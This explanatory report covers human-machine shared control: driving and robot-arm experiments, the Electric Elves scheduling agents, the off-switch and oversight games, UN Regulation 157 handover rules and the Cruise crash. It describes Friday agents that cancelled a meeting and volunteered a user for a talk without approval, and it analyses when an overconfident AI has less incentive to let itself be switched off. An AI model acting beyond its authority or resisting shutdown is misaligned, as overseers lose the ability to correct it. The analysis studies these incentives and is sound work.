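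With haptic help, drivers followed a more consistent path, changed lanes with less sideways force and got off the collision course sooner, but they left less room when passing the stationary car. Van Dintel attributes this to the software, which guided every lane change over four seconds. Drivers with a five-second budget took about two seconds to respond, so they reached the obstacle with the guided manoeuvre only three-quarters complete. They tried to turn more sharply, and the motor resisted. The driver and the motor pushed against each other more with the five-second budget than with the seven-second one.

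Drivers ran into the stationary car four times with switched control and once with haptic control. This difference doesn't clearly favour haptic control, because in all five cases the driver had failed to react to the alarm in time, and the two systems behaved identically until the driver reacted. Drivers rated the two systems about equally useful and satisfying.

Unlike the car at the roadworks, Van Dintel's software also had a known lane to guide the driver into. At the roadworks, the motor may pull the driver towards the cones, so it would probably be better for it to damp sudden wheel movements than to favour either set of lines. A four-second fade may also be too short, because the drivers in Leeds wandered most between 10 and 15 seconds after the automation stopped.

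### Switching or blending

De Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that directly compare traded and blended control. One of the clearest, from Delft University of Technology, involves opening a drawer.

In Hofland's (2018) *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks*, twelve people opened a simulated drawer with a remote-controlled robot arm. Under traded control, the robot worked by itself until the participant pressed the space bar to take full manual control. Under haptic control, the participant moved the arm throughout, while a gentle force guided their hand along the software's path. Participants also opened the drawer without assistance. The software had the drawer's exact position in half of the assisted trials, but in the other half its model was 4 cm off, enough to make the gripper miss the handle or jam.

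| | Average time | Peak collision force | Time touching the tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 6.7 s | 61 N | 0.29 s |
| Traded, accurate model | 4.8 s | 20 N | 0.01 s |
| Haptic, accurate model | 4.8 s | 65 N | 0.18 s |
| Traded, model 4 cm off | 9.3 s | 63 N | 1.39 s |
| Haptic, model 4 cm off | 6.2 s | 64 N | 0.35 s |

When the model was accurate, traded and haptic control took the same time, but the robot by itself was much gentler on the drawer. When the model was inaccurate, participants took three seconds longer under traded control than under haptic control. Under traded control, they were slow to notice that the gripper was pressing on the tabletop, whereas people moving the arm themselves corrected it early. Haptic guidance still helped when it was off by 4 cm, perhaps because it was wrong in only one direction.

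The result depends on how often the software is wrong. If it were wrong once in a hundred drawers and these times still held, both schemes would average 4.8 seconds. Traded control would then be the better choice, since it is gentler and the person only has to watch. But the times might not hold, because Hofland's participants were alert to a robot that failed half the time. Someone who had watched 99 drawers open smoothly would probably react more slowly to a failure on the hundredth. Hofland also left out the countdown that followed each press of the space bar, which makes traded control look faster than it was.

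Driving researchers reach a similar conclusion. De Winter and colleagues disagreed for years about which scheme was better, and settled on traded control for simple environments and shared control for moderately complex ones. Abbink and colleagues prefer traded control when the machine can reliably identify the situations it can't handle and warn the person in time. They favour shared control when conditions can change too quickly for that, but acknowledge there is little solid evidence that shared control avoids the known problems of traded control.

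The disagreement is partly about what blending is for. De Winter argued in 2011 that it improves driving only slightly compared with manual control. Abbink answers that it is meant to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's errors. Hofland's and Bhardwaj's results support him, at least for attentive drivers. But a driver who must stay involved can't read email, so blending throughout the journey would remove the main attraction of a Level 3 car.

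### Correcting a pretrained robot

Robotics researchers have used blending more widely than switching. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, examined 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted 32 that blended inputs and 12 that traded control. The evidence from users is limited. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, and the median for the larger studies was 10. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, so they reveal little about how people would treat such a robot after living with it for months.

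The review also covers robots run by large pretrained models, which can do many tasks but are still unreliable in unfamiliar settings. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested ways to correct one such model, π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. If somebody moves an object, π0.5 may reach for the place where similar objects stood in its training data. An operator watched the arm and could nudge it at any time. As long as the operator did nothing, the robot kept full control, so silence meant yes. When the operator did step in, one of three rules set the robot's weight a:

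- Fixed blending set a to 0.5.
- Full takeover set a to 0.
- An agreement rule set a to 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the operator's command and the robot's.

Under the agreement rule, a is 0.998 when the two commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposed. The robot therefore gives way when the operator clearly wants something else. Zhou and colleagues tried all three rules on ten simulated tasks with altered objects, positions or instructions:

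| | Success rate | Average time | Share of time with operator input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Fixed blending | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Full takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
| Agreement rule | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |
| Operator alone | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |

A little human help made a large difference. Full takeover (traded control) did about as well as fixed blending, so most of the gain seems to come from letting a person correct the robot occasionally, however the commands are combined. The differences between the three rules are hard to interpret because the same operator did all of these trials, using a gamepad for the agreement rule and a keyboard for the other two.

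On a real robot arm, the model alone succeeded in 27% of trials, fixed blending in 93%, and the agreement rule in 98%. The operator alone succeeded every time and was about as fast on two of the three tasks, but had to steer much more.

The agreement rule measures whether the two commands agree, not which is correct, so it gives an odd result at the post. If the post is one metre ahead, the person's command points 1 m forward and 0.3 m left, and the software's points 1 m forward and 0.3 m right. Both are mostly forward, so cos θ is about 0.83 and a is 0.99. The robot misses the post, but it goes right, and the person's command has almost no effect. The person could bring a down to about 0.15 by pushing the joystick straight to the left, if they knew to.

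Hagenow and colleagues describe another approach, in which the person's input influences the movement as the model generates it. The resulting movement stays close to those the model has learned, so it is less likely to be a bad compromise between two of them. This is closer to Trautman's idea, but it isn't clearly better in practice. On chains of simulated kitchen tasks, one such method lowered π0.5's success rate per task from 91.3% to 89.4%, while the agreement rule raised it to 94.9%. The operator gave about twice as much input under the agreement rule, which may explain some of the gap.

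### Commands that have no average

Zhou and colleagues had the robot's gripper close if either the operator or the model commanded it to, rather than blending the two commands, because a half-closed gripper may not hold anything. As a result, neither the operator nor the model can open the gripper while the other is commanding it to close.

Averaging the human and machine commands makes sense for quantities such as speed, force and steering angle, if the values in between are safe and the person can see the effect and correct it immediately. It works best when the person and the machine have the same goal and differ only on how fast or how far to move.

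A payment fails these tests even though the amount is a number. If an agent proposes to pay a €1,000 invoice and the person wants to pay nothing, the average is €500, which underpays a genuine supplier or gives a fraudster half the money. If they disagree about the recipient, averaging the two account numbers may produce a stranger's account or one that doesn't exist. The person also can't notice a payment going wrong and correct it partway through, as a driver can when steering, because the money leaves in one step.

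A person and an agent can still work on the invoice together, with one drafting the payment and the other correcting it. But the payment either goes out or doesn't, so designers give the person an approval step instead of a share of the command, and the agent has to wait for an answer.

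## How long to wait for someone who may not answer

An agent that asks a person to approve a payment needs a plan in case no answer comes. Around 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California ran into this problem with its own meetings. The group had built Electric Elves, a team of software agents that handled office chores. Each researcher had an agent named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a research talk and order lunch. Friday sent its questions to the user's workstation or a handheld device.

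Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday but was often away from the screen. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version of Friday learned from its user's past answers when to decide for itself and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because Friday had told them nothing.

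The researchers then added a timeout, so that Friday made the decision if the user did not answer within five minutes. This worked better at first, but when the group began running the agents around the clock, a timeout led Pynadath's Friday to cancel the weekly research meeting by mistake, and another led Tambe's Friday to volunteer him for a talk he did not want to give. A third Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

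The five-minute timeout did not suit most of the questions. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If a user who has not yet answered is equally likely to do so in any minute, about 63% of those at a workstation will answer within five minutes, but only 8% of those with a handheld device. So when a user was out of the office, the timeout usually expired first and Friday made the decision.

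### Buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single timeout with what they call transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence of steps, each of which either gives the decision to someone or buys more time to make it. They write H for asking the human, A for letting the agent decide and D for buying time:

| Strategy | What Friday does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| H | Asks the user and waits indefinitely |
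| H(5) A | Asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| H(5) D H(15) A | Asks, delays the meeting after five minutes, waits up to 15 more, then decides |

Colleagues who know that the meeting has been delayed until 3:15 can stay at their desks, so not knowing whether the user is coming does less harm for the next quarter of an hour. Similarly, a car that slows gently while its alarm sounds gives its driver more time to respond.

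To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues estimate how good each party's decision would be and how soon each is likely to make it. They then subtract the harm done by buying time and the harm that builds up while nobody has decided. Buying time helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer soon, because a user who almost never answers will probably not use the extra time and one who answers quickly will not need it. Repeated delays also become more annoying, so the researchers' settings ruled out delaying the same meeting a fourth time.

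The best strategy depended on the meeting and on where the user was. These are the values that the researchers calculated, in arbitrary units:

| Meeting and user | Decide at once | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay the meeting, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
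| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

When the user was away from a large meeting, asking was worth no more than deciding at once, because a reply was unlikely to arrive before the penalty for waiting grew large. Waiting indefinitely scored far below zero in every case, partly because the researchers assumed that this penalty grew exponentially.

When the researchers varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday asked most often at middling values. When the penalty was low, Friday's mistakes did little harm, so it could decide for itself. When the penalty was high, a slow reply was too great a risk, so Friday again decided for itself, even though its decision was likely to be worse.

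The group used the new version from June to December 2000. The new version had ten regular users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. According to Scerri and colleagues, it never repeated the earlier version's serious mistakes, and its remaining errors were mostly asking questions a few minutes too early. Users could limit Friday's authority, and some barred it from moving meetings to lunchtime.

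This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the agents on their own group, with no comparison group. People also adapted to the agents, and some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday classified them as late and delayed the meeting.

Choosing speakers for research talks, one of Friday's jobs, did not need such elaborate planning. The agents collected bids from everyone's Friday, and the pattern of bids and the harm caused by waiting varied little from talk to talk. Three lines of code, which waited for a person and then let the agent decide, closed the bidding at about the same time as the full planner. A fixed timeout can therefore work well when the situation hardly changes between decisions.

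### When to take the decision back

Consider the strategy of asking a person, waiting until time T and then letting the machine decide. Let h be the value of the person's decision, m the value of the machine's, and W(t) the wait cost by time t. Let f(t) describe how likely the person is to answer at time t, and let S(T) be the chance that they have not answered by T. The expected value of the strategy is:

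V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [h − W(t)] dt + S(T) [m − W(T)]

The integral covers the people who answer in time, and the last term covers those who don't. Scerri and colleagues point out that differentiating such a formula gives the best time to take the decision back. Since S falls at the rate f, the two W(T) terms multiplied by f(T) cancel out, which leaves:

V′(T) = f(T) (h − m) − S(T) W′(T)

Setting this to zero and dividing by S(T) gives the rule:

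[f(T) / S(T)] × (h − m) = W′(T)

The fraction f(T)/S(T) is the response rate among people who have yet to answer. The left side is therefore the expected gain from waiting another moment, and the right side is the loss from that delay. The machine should keep waiting while the left side is larger.

To put illustrative numbers on this, let the response rate be 0.2 per second, so that people take five seconds on average. The person's decision is worth 100 and the machine's 60, and the wait cost is 0.5t², which rises at a rate of t per second. The rule then gives:

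0.2 × (100 − 60) = T, so T = 8 seconds

By then about 80% of people have answered. For each of the other 20%, decision quality falls by 40 units, which averages 8.1 across everyone. Waiting subtracts another 11.9 on average, leaving a value of about 80, compared with 60 for acting at once and 75 for waiting indefinitely.

Now replace the machine's decision with a fallback worth 80. The car at the roadworks, for example, might slow to a stop instead of guessing. The best T falls to 0.2 × (100 − 80) = 4 seconds, and the value rises to about 86:

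| Longest wait | Machine's decision worth 60 | Fallback worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 |
| 4 s | 77.2 | 86.2 |
| 8 s | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| 12 s | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| No limit | 75 | 75 |

A good fallback shortens the wait because the person has less to add. An answer improves the outcome by 20 instead of 40, so the rising loss from waiting exceeds the expected gain sooner. With a four-second limit, the machine acts without an answer from about 45% of people, more than twice as many as before, but it loses less each time.

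The wait should be much longer when the default is harmful. If the machine's decision were worth −100, the best T would be 40 seconds, by which time almost everyone would have answered. Friday used a five-minute timeout regardless of how harmful the default was. Delaying a meeting for an absent user does little damage, but cancelling it can waste a whole group's plans, so Friday should have waited longer before cancelling.

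With a constant response rate, the rule produces a timeout only if the wait cost accelerates. If the cost rose by a steady 5 units per second, the expected gain of 8 would always exceed that increase, so the machine should wait indefinitely. If the cost rose by a steady 10 units per second, the machine should not ask at all.

But the response rate is rarely constant, because silence is evidence that the person isn't there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person is away and won't answer. After ten seconds without a reply, the chance that they are present has fallen to about 12%, and the response rate has fallen with it. In the example where the machine's decision is worth 60, the best T drops from 8 seconds to about 3. The engineer at lunch is a similar case, but the wait cost is close to zero, so the agent can leave the question open. Drivers' takeover times, which have a long tail,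 don't follow a constant rate either.

Estimating h − m is harder than doing the calculation, because the machine is uncertain about its own judgement but must use it to estimate how much better the person's decision would be than its own.

### Why an uncertain machine gains by asking

The gap between the two decisions depends on what the machine doesn't know. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with a robot that a person can switch off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, which includes disabling the off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

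In the database example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that nobody uses the database. Deleting it is worth 10 if nobody uses it and −50 if somebody does. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deletes without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks an engineer who always chooses correctly | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |

Asking is worth 5 more than the best alternative, because the engineer prevents the harmful deletion and allows the useful one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If U is the value of the action and the person is rational, meaning that they allow it exactly when it benefits them, the gain from asking is:

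Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

Here the gain from asking is 5, the smaller of 9 and 5. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. It comes from the information in the engineer's answer. If the engineer answered by flipping a coin, asking would be worth only 2, half the value of going ahead.

But people are not perfectly rational. If the engineer makes the wrong choice with probability q, asking is worth 9(1 − q) − 5q, or 9 − 14q. This beats deleting without asking if q is below about 36%. If the agent is 99% sure that nobody uses the database, deleting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.4q, so asking is better only if the engineer is wrong less than 5% of the time. An agent that is completely certain has reason to defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and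 colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

But the agent's certainty may be misplaced. An overconfident agent may fail silently, or mistake a correct refusal for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that an agent has less incentive to let itself be switched off if it is too certain and knows the person is irrational. Even an agent that knows exactly what the engineer wants may lack a fact the engineer has, such as who added the recent entries.

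The size of the problem depends on what kind of mistakes people make. The fixed error rate used above is a simplification, and *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly treats the person as rational with a certain probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, by contrast, assume that people err less often when more is at stake. Under one setting of their formula, the engineer would refuse the harmless deletion 27% of the time but approve the harmful one less than 1% of the time. Asking would then be worth about 6.5, still more than the 4 from going ahead. The formula may overestimate the accuracy of engineers who approve requests out of habit.

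In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a machine that learns what a person wants from their past choices. The person makes mistakes mainly when choosing between options of similar value. Benavoli and colleagues too find that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

In the off-switch game, the person always answers and waiting has no penalty. If answers take time and waiting has a penalty, the waiting rule applies, with the gain from asking in place of h − m. At a response rate of 0.2 per second, the agent that is 90% sure, whose gain from asking is 5 units, can expect to gain 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit from each further second of waiting. The agent that is 99% sure can expect only 0.1 units, so it should give up sooner if the penalty for waiting is the same for both.

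### When the person can act only if asked

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to tasks with many steps. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

One of their examples is a user who is hosting a party from 8 pm and wants the agent to unlock the front door for everyone invited by email. The agent has to work out which emails count as invitations. If it does this without review, there is an 80% chance of a mistake that costs 40 units, an expected loss of 32. Asking costs 3 and so does overseeing. Leaving aside the rest of the task, the four joint choices are worth:

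| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action runs: −32 | Proposed action runs: −35 |
| Agent asks | Proposed action runs: −35 | Person reviews the action: −6 |

The person can intervene only if the agent asks, so safety depends on the agent doing so. If the agent plays, the action runs even when the person has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to represent highly autonomous systems in which forcing an intervention would be impractical or too expensive. The driver at the roadworks has more authority, because the driver can turn the wheel at any time.

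Overman and Bayati's first theorem gives conditions under which an agent that benefits from asking less cannot make the person worse off. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which a shared quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes behaviour. The person's value is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The theorem also requires what they call the ask-burden assumption, that this remainder does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

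If the agent gains 3 by playing at some step, for instance, the potential rises by 3, and the person gains at least 3 provided the remainder doesn't fall. But a person who learns something useful from being asked might lose 5 through the remainder and end up 2 worse off. The ask-burden assumption rules this out.

A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same reward. The theorem then adds very little, since anything that benefits one benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati also cover rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward is within κ of a common one, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. They tested this on a simulated grid with patches of lava, using κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The limit was therefore 200, while the penalty for entering the lava was 50, so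 the guarantee allowed a loss as large as four of these penalties. The trained players avoided the lava completely.

The second theorem assumes a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. It also assumes that the agent and the person can work together in at least one way that never leads to an unsafe action. The safe way with the least oversight is then stable, because neither the agent nor the person can reduce the penalties alone without risking an unsafe action.

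The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will settle on it. In the party example, never asking and never overseeing is also stable, because a player who changed alone would lower the payoff from −32 to −35. The agent has no reason to keep asking if nobody reviews its requests, and the person has no reason to stay alert if the agent never asks. But the person only has to oversee more than about 9% of the time for asking to benefit the agent, because the expected gain of 0.09 × 32 roughly offsets the penalty of 3 for asking.

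Overman and Bayati tested whether two players could learn to coordinate on 144 tasks like the party one, adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark that simulates tools such as email and payment services. Language models played both the agent and the person. They started from the same 30-billion-parameter model, and each then learned separately from the shared reward. They trained on 114 of the tasks and took the other 30 as a test. Averaged over ten training runs, they made these choices:

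| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asked | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Simulated person oversaw | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The models were instructed to choose asking or overseeing when a task was unclear or risky, and early in training both already did so at about 85% of the risky steps. This was a favourable start, far from the arrangement in which nobody asks and nobody oversees. The simulated person also answered immediately, and the researchers set up the tasks so that asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm. The two models learned which steps needed a review, but a real host might be busy with the party when the request arrived, or might approve the guest list without reading it.

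## What the machine does when nobody takes over

An agent waiting for permission to unlock a front door can leave it locked, but a car whose driver doesn't answer the alarm normally has to stop itself. Engineers call this automatic action a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and it should end in a stable, stopped state called a minimal-risk condition. The risk is minimal only compared with driving on. Other drivers can run into a stopped car, and in San Francisco in 2023 a robotaxi dragged a woman along the road while trying to get out of the way of traffic.

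### From the alarm to a standstill

United Nations Regulation 157 sets out the whole sequence for automated lane-keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The current series of amendments took effect in January 2023 and raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

Even before any alarm sounds, the car must keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. It needs at least two signs of availability from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a conscious head movement. Without them it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warning and 10 seconds of the takeover alarm. At 100 km/h, the car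 would travel about 1.5 km in that time before starting its automatic stop. Manufacturers can set shorter limits. The car also drives itself throughout, so the delay matters less than it would with a sleeping driver in an ordinary car.

How early the request comes depends on the reason for it. A planned event is one known in advance, such as the exit where the car will leave the motorway. The car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 100 km/h it covers 278 metres in ten seconds and needs another 96 to stop at 4 metres per second squared, so the request has to come at least 374 metres before the exit. At 130 km/h the distance is 524 metres.

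For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, the car has to ask as soon as it detects the problem. After the request, the sequence runs like this:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and shuts off the email |
| By 4 s | Escalates the warning and adds vibration if it wasn't already using it |
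| Until the manoeuvre starts | Keeps driving, and may slow down, but stops only if the situation requires it |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| At standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until somebody drives it away |

The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the takeover request before starting the manoeuvre, and the rule sets no latest time. Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in the simulator experiments, though some unhurried volunteers took more than twenty. If the car started sooner, it would more often stop on a motorway when the driver was just about to take over. After a severe failure, such as the loss of the brakes or the power supply, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

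At the roadworks the cones are only 300 metres away. A car that held its speed for ten seconds would be 22 metres from them, much too close to stop. But the regulation also requires the car to stop for a blocked lane, even during the alarm, so it begins to brake after about six seconds as part of its ordinary driving. When the ten seconds are up, it is travelling at roughly 58 km/h with 44 metres left, and the minimal-risk manoeuvre only has to finish the stop.

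Once the vehicle has stopped, the driver can't switch the automation back on until someone restarts the engine. This presumably discourages drivers from treating the automatic stop as a convenience.

### How hard the car may brake, and who can overrule it

During a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the car is meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may brake harder for a moment, for example to jolt the driver into paying attention, or for longer if something has failed badly.

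When a collision is too close for gentler braking to prevent it, the car must begin an emergency manoeuvre at once, without waiting for a human to take over, and brake fully if necessary. It may also swerve, but it can cross a lane marking only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough to assess the danger there. It must predict that the swerve will be at least as safe as braking. When the danger has passed, the system carries on driving.

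The regulation's detailed rules qualify the driver's right to override the system:

- Steering overrides the car only above a set force and duration, and the threshold varies with whether the driver is paying attention.
- Braking harder than the car overrides its speed control, but doesn't switch the system off unless the driver is also holding the wheel.
- During an alarm, the car may hand over once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors.
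- The car may weaken or suppress any input that it judges would cause an imminent collision.

The attention check in these rules closely resembles the one in the four-state handover described earlier. If a driver brakes hard while holding a magazine in both hands, the car slows but keeps steering itself. The last rule is a form of hard protection, so the wheel could fail to respond when a driver swerves around an object that the sensors missed.

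The regulation also covers the unsteady seconds after a takeover. The car may not switch to a more limited mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because the driver might misjudge how much the car was still doing. It may give corrective steering help that gradually fades, much like the weakening motor in the blending experiments. Automatic emergency braking must stay on.

### Newer rules, and fewer cars

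GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four supplements, which deal with matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, and it describes none of them as changing these timings. A separate regulation, No. 171, covers driver assistance systems, which still require the driver to watch the road. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the UN working party was still clarifying how such systems should define an attentive driver.

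The UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving, Regulation 185, in June 2026, but they are not yet in force because countries can object until the end of January 2027. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes how the new framework separates systems that rely on a "fallback user" from those that don't. A system that relies on one must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If the person doesn't respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition".

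NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the United States belongs to a different vehicle agreement and would have to adopt a parallel version in its own law. In the European Union, manufacturers can already register driverless vehicles, but only up to 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that cap, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h.

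A Level 3 car like the one at the roadworks has become harder to buy. In early 2026, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, only BMW's 7 Series and Mercedes' S-Class and EQS offered the option. BMW then dropped it, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. Its system worked only up to 60 km/h and, as BMWBlog points out, not in construction zones, so it would not have helped at the roadworks. Mercedes has put driver-supervised assistance in the latest US S-Class, though WardsAuto reports that it is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). By November 2026, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* described both companies as having left Level 3 for the time being.

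China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. They were still the only two in October 2026, according to 汽车显微镜's *我国获批L3级自动驾驶车型有哪些？* (2026). Fleet operators run them on designated roads. People's Daily's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reported that one fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by then. BYD's test permit lets it drive at up to 120 km/h but not sell the cars, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

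Private buyers in Europe and China apparently can't order a new Level 3 car now. Demand depends partly on how long the driver has to take over, because someone who may have to respond within ten seconds can't do much with the freedom from driving. But owners of older Level 3 BMWs and Mercedes still drive under these rules, and the same question of where to stop applies to driverless taxis.

### Three ways to stop

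Regulation 157 requires the car to choose the stopping place that reduces risk most in the circumstances. This might be a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or simply the lane the car is in. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, distinguishes a straight stop from an in-lane stop, and both from manoeuvres that take the car out of the traffic lane. They need increasing amounts of working equipment:

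| Manoeuvre | Control needed | Sensing needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | The car's own speed, and ideally what is ahead | The car may leave its lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brakes and steering | The lane's position and the traffic ahead | The car stands in a live lane |
| Stop outside the lane | Brakes, steering and often some engine power | Also the traffic beside and behind, and a free space | The car may hit somebody on the way |

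A straight stop can be safe on a straight road. On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car braking from 100 km/h at 4 metres per second squared without steering would end up more than 4.5 metres off course, which is wider than a lane. From 60 km/h, it would end up about 60 centimetres off course. A straight stop on a motorway is therefore a last resort for a car that has lost its steering control or can no longer tell where the lane goes.

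An in-lane stop avoids this problem, but drivers behind may not expect a stationary car. The danger grows with their speed, which probably explains why Regulation 157 lets a system exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre. At lower speeds, typically in a traffic jam, the car can stop where it is.

Changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder takes longer and demands more of the sensors. The car normally has to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins, unless the shoulder is about to end or it can change lanes as safely as in normal driving. It signals first, and aims not to make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared. Even if it detects nobody behind, it has to allow for a vehicle just beyond the range of its sensors. On a hard shoulder, it assumes this vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h or at 40 km/h more than its own speed,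 whichever is lower.

The shoulder is the best place to stop, but reaching it requires the most equipment, and the car may be stopping because some of that equipment has failed. A designer therefore can't choose the shoulder in every case. A car with a dead rear radar may have to stop in its own lane. If it also can't detect the lane markings, Regulation 157 still requires it to follow a sensible path based on the road and the surrounding traffic.

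No stopping place is safe in every situation. A car that stops in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in front of a fire station can put other people in danger, and San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews. These are good reasons to program a stopped car to move out of the road, but it can only do so safely if it can detect what is around and underneath it.

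### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road near the corner of Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They give this sequence:

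1. The Cruise car braked hard but hit the woman, ran over her and came to a stop.
2. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact from the side.
3. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over, so the car set off again with the woman underneath.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h), and stopped for good.

The car stopped the second time because its diagnostics detected that one wheel was moving differently from the others, not because the software recognised what had happened. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of one of the car's side cameras from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as part of a person. She survived with serious injuries.

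Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Few drivers would have had time to stop before the first collision, because the woman landed directly in front of the car after somebody else hit her. The dragging was avoidable, and it happened because the car carried out its minimal-risk manoeuvre.

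California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after this kind of crash. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might otherwise have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing could easily miss a case that rare.

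Pulling over after a minor scrape is often reasonable, and many human drivers do it. But here, driving off with a person under the car could have killed her, while staying put after a harmless scrape would only have delayed some traffic. The waiting rule in the previous section would also favour staying put.

Other rules tend to keep a car in place after a crash. Regulation 157 requires a car to respond, for example by stopping, to any collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise, and then to request a takeover. The European rules for self-parking cars require a damaged vehicle to go straight to its minimal-risk condition, which it may leave once a person has switched it to manual mode and is driving. But these rules depend on the car detecting the damage. The Cruise car detected a collision but misjudged what kind, so a rule that treated all collisions alike might have worked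 better than one that distinguished between them.

### Advice from a distance

Because a robotaxi has no driver in the seat, companies employ workers who can see through the car's cameras and respond to its requests for help. In SAE International's terminology, remote assistance means that the worker gives information or advice while the car still does the driving. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

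If a robotaxi reached the same roadworks cones, it might slow down and send a remote assistant its camera images with a query about whether the left lane is open. The assistant could confirm this or draw a suggested path around the cones. The car would still control its speed, monitor for workers stepping out and reject any path it assessed as unsafe. A remote driver, by contrast, would drive the car through the gap using a wheel and pedals. Vay, a German company, uses remote driving to deliver rental cars to customers, who then drive themselves.

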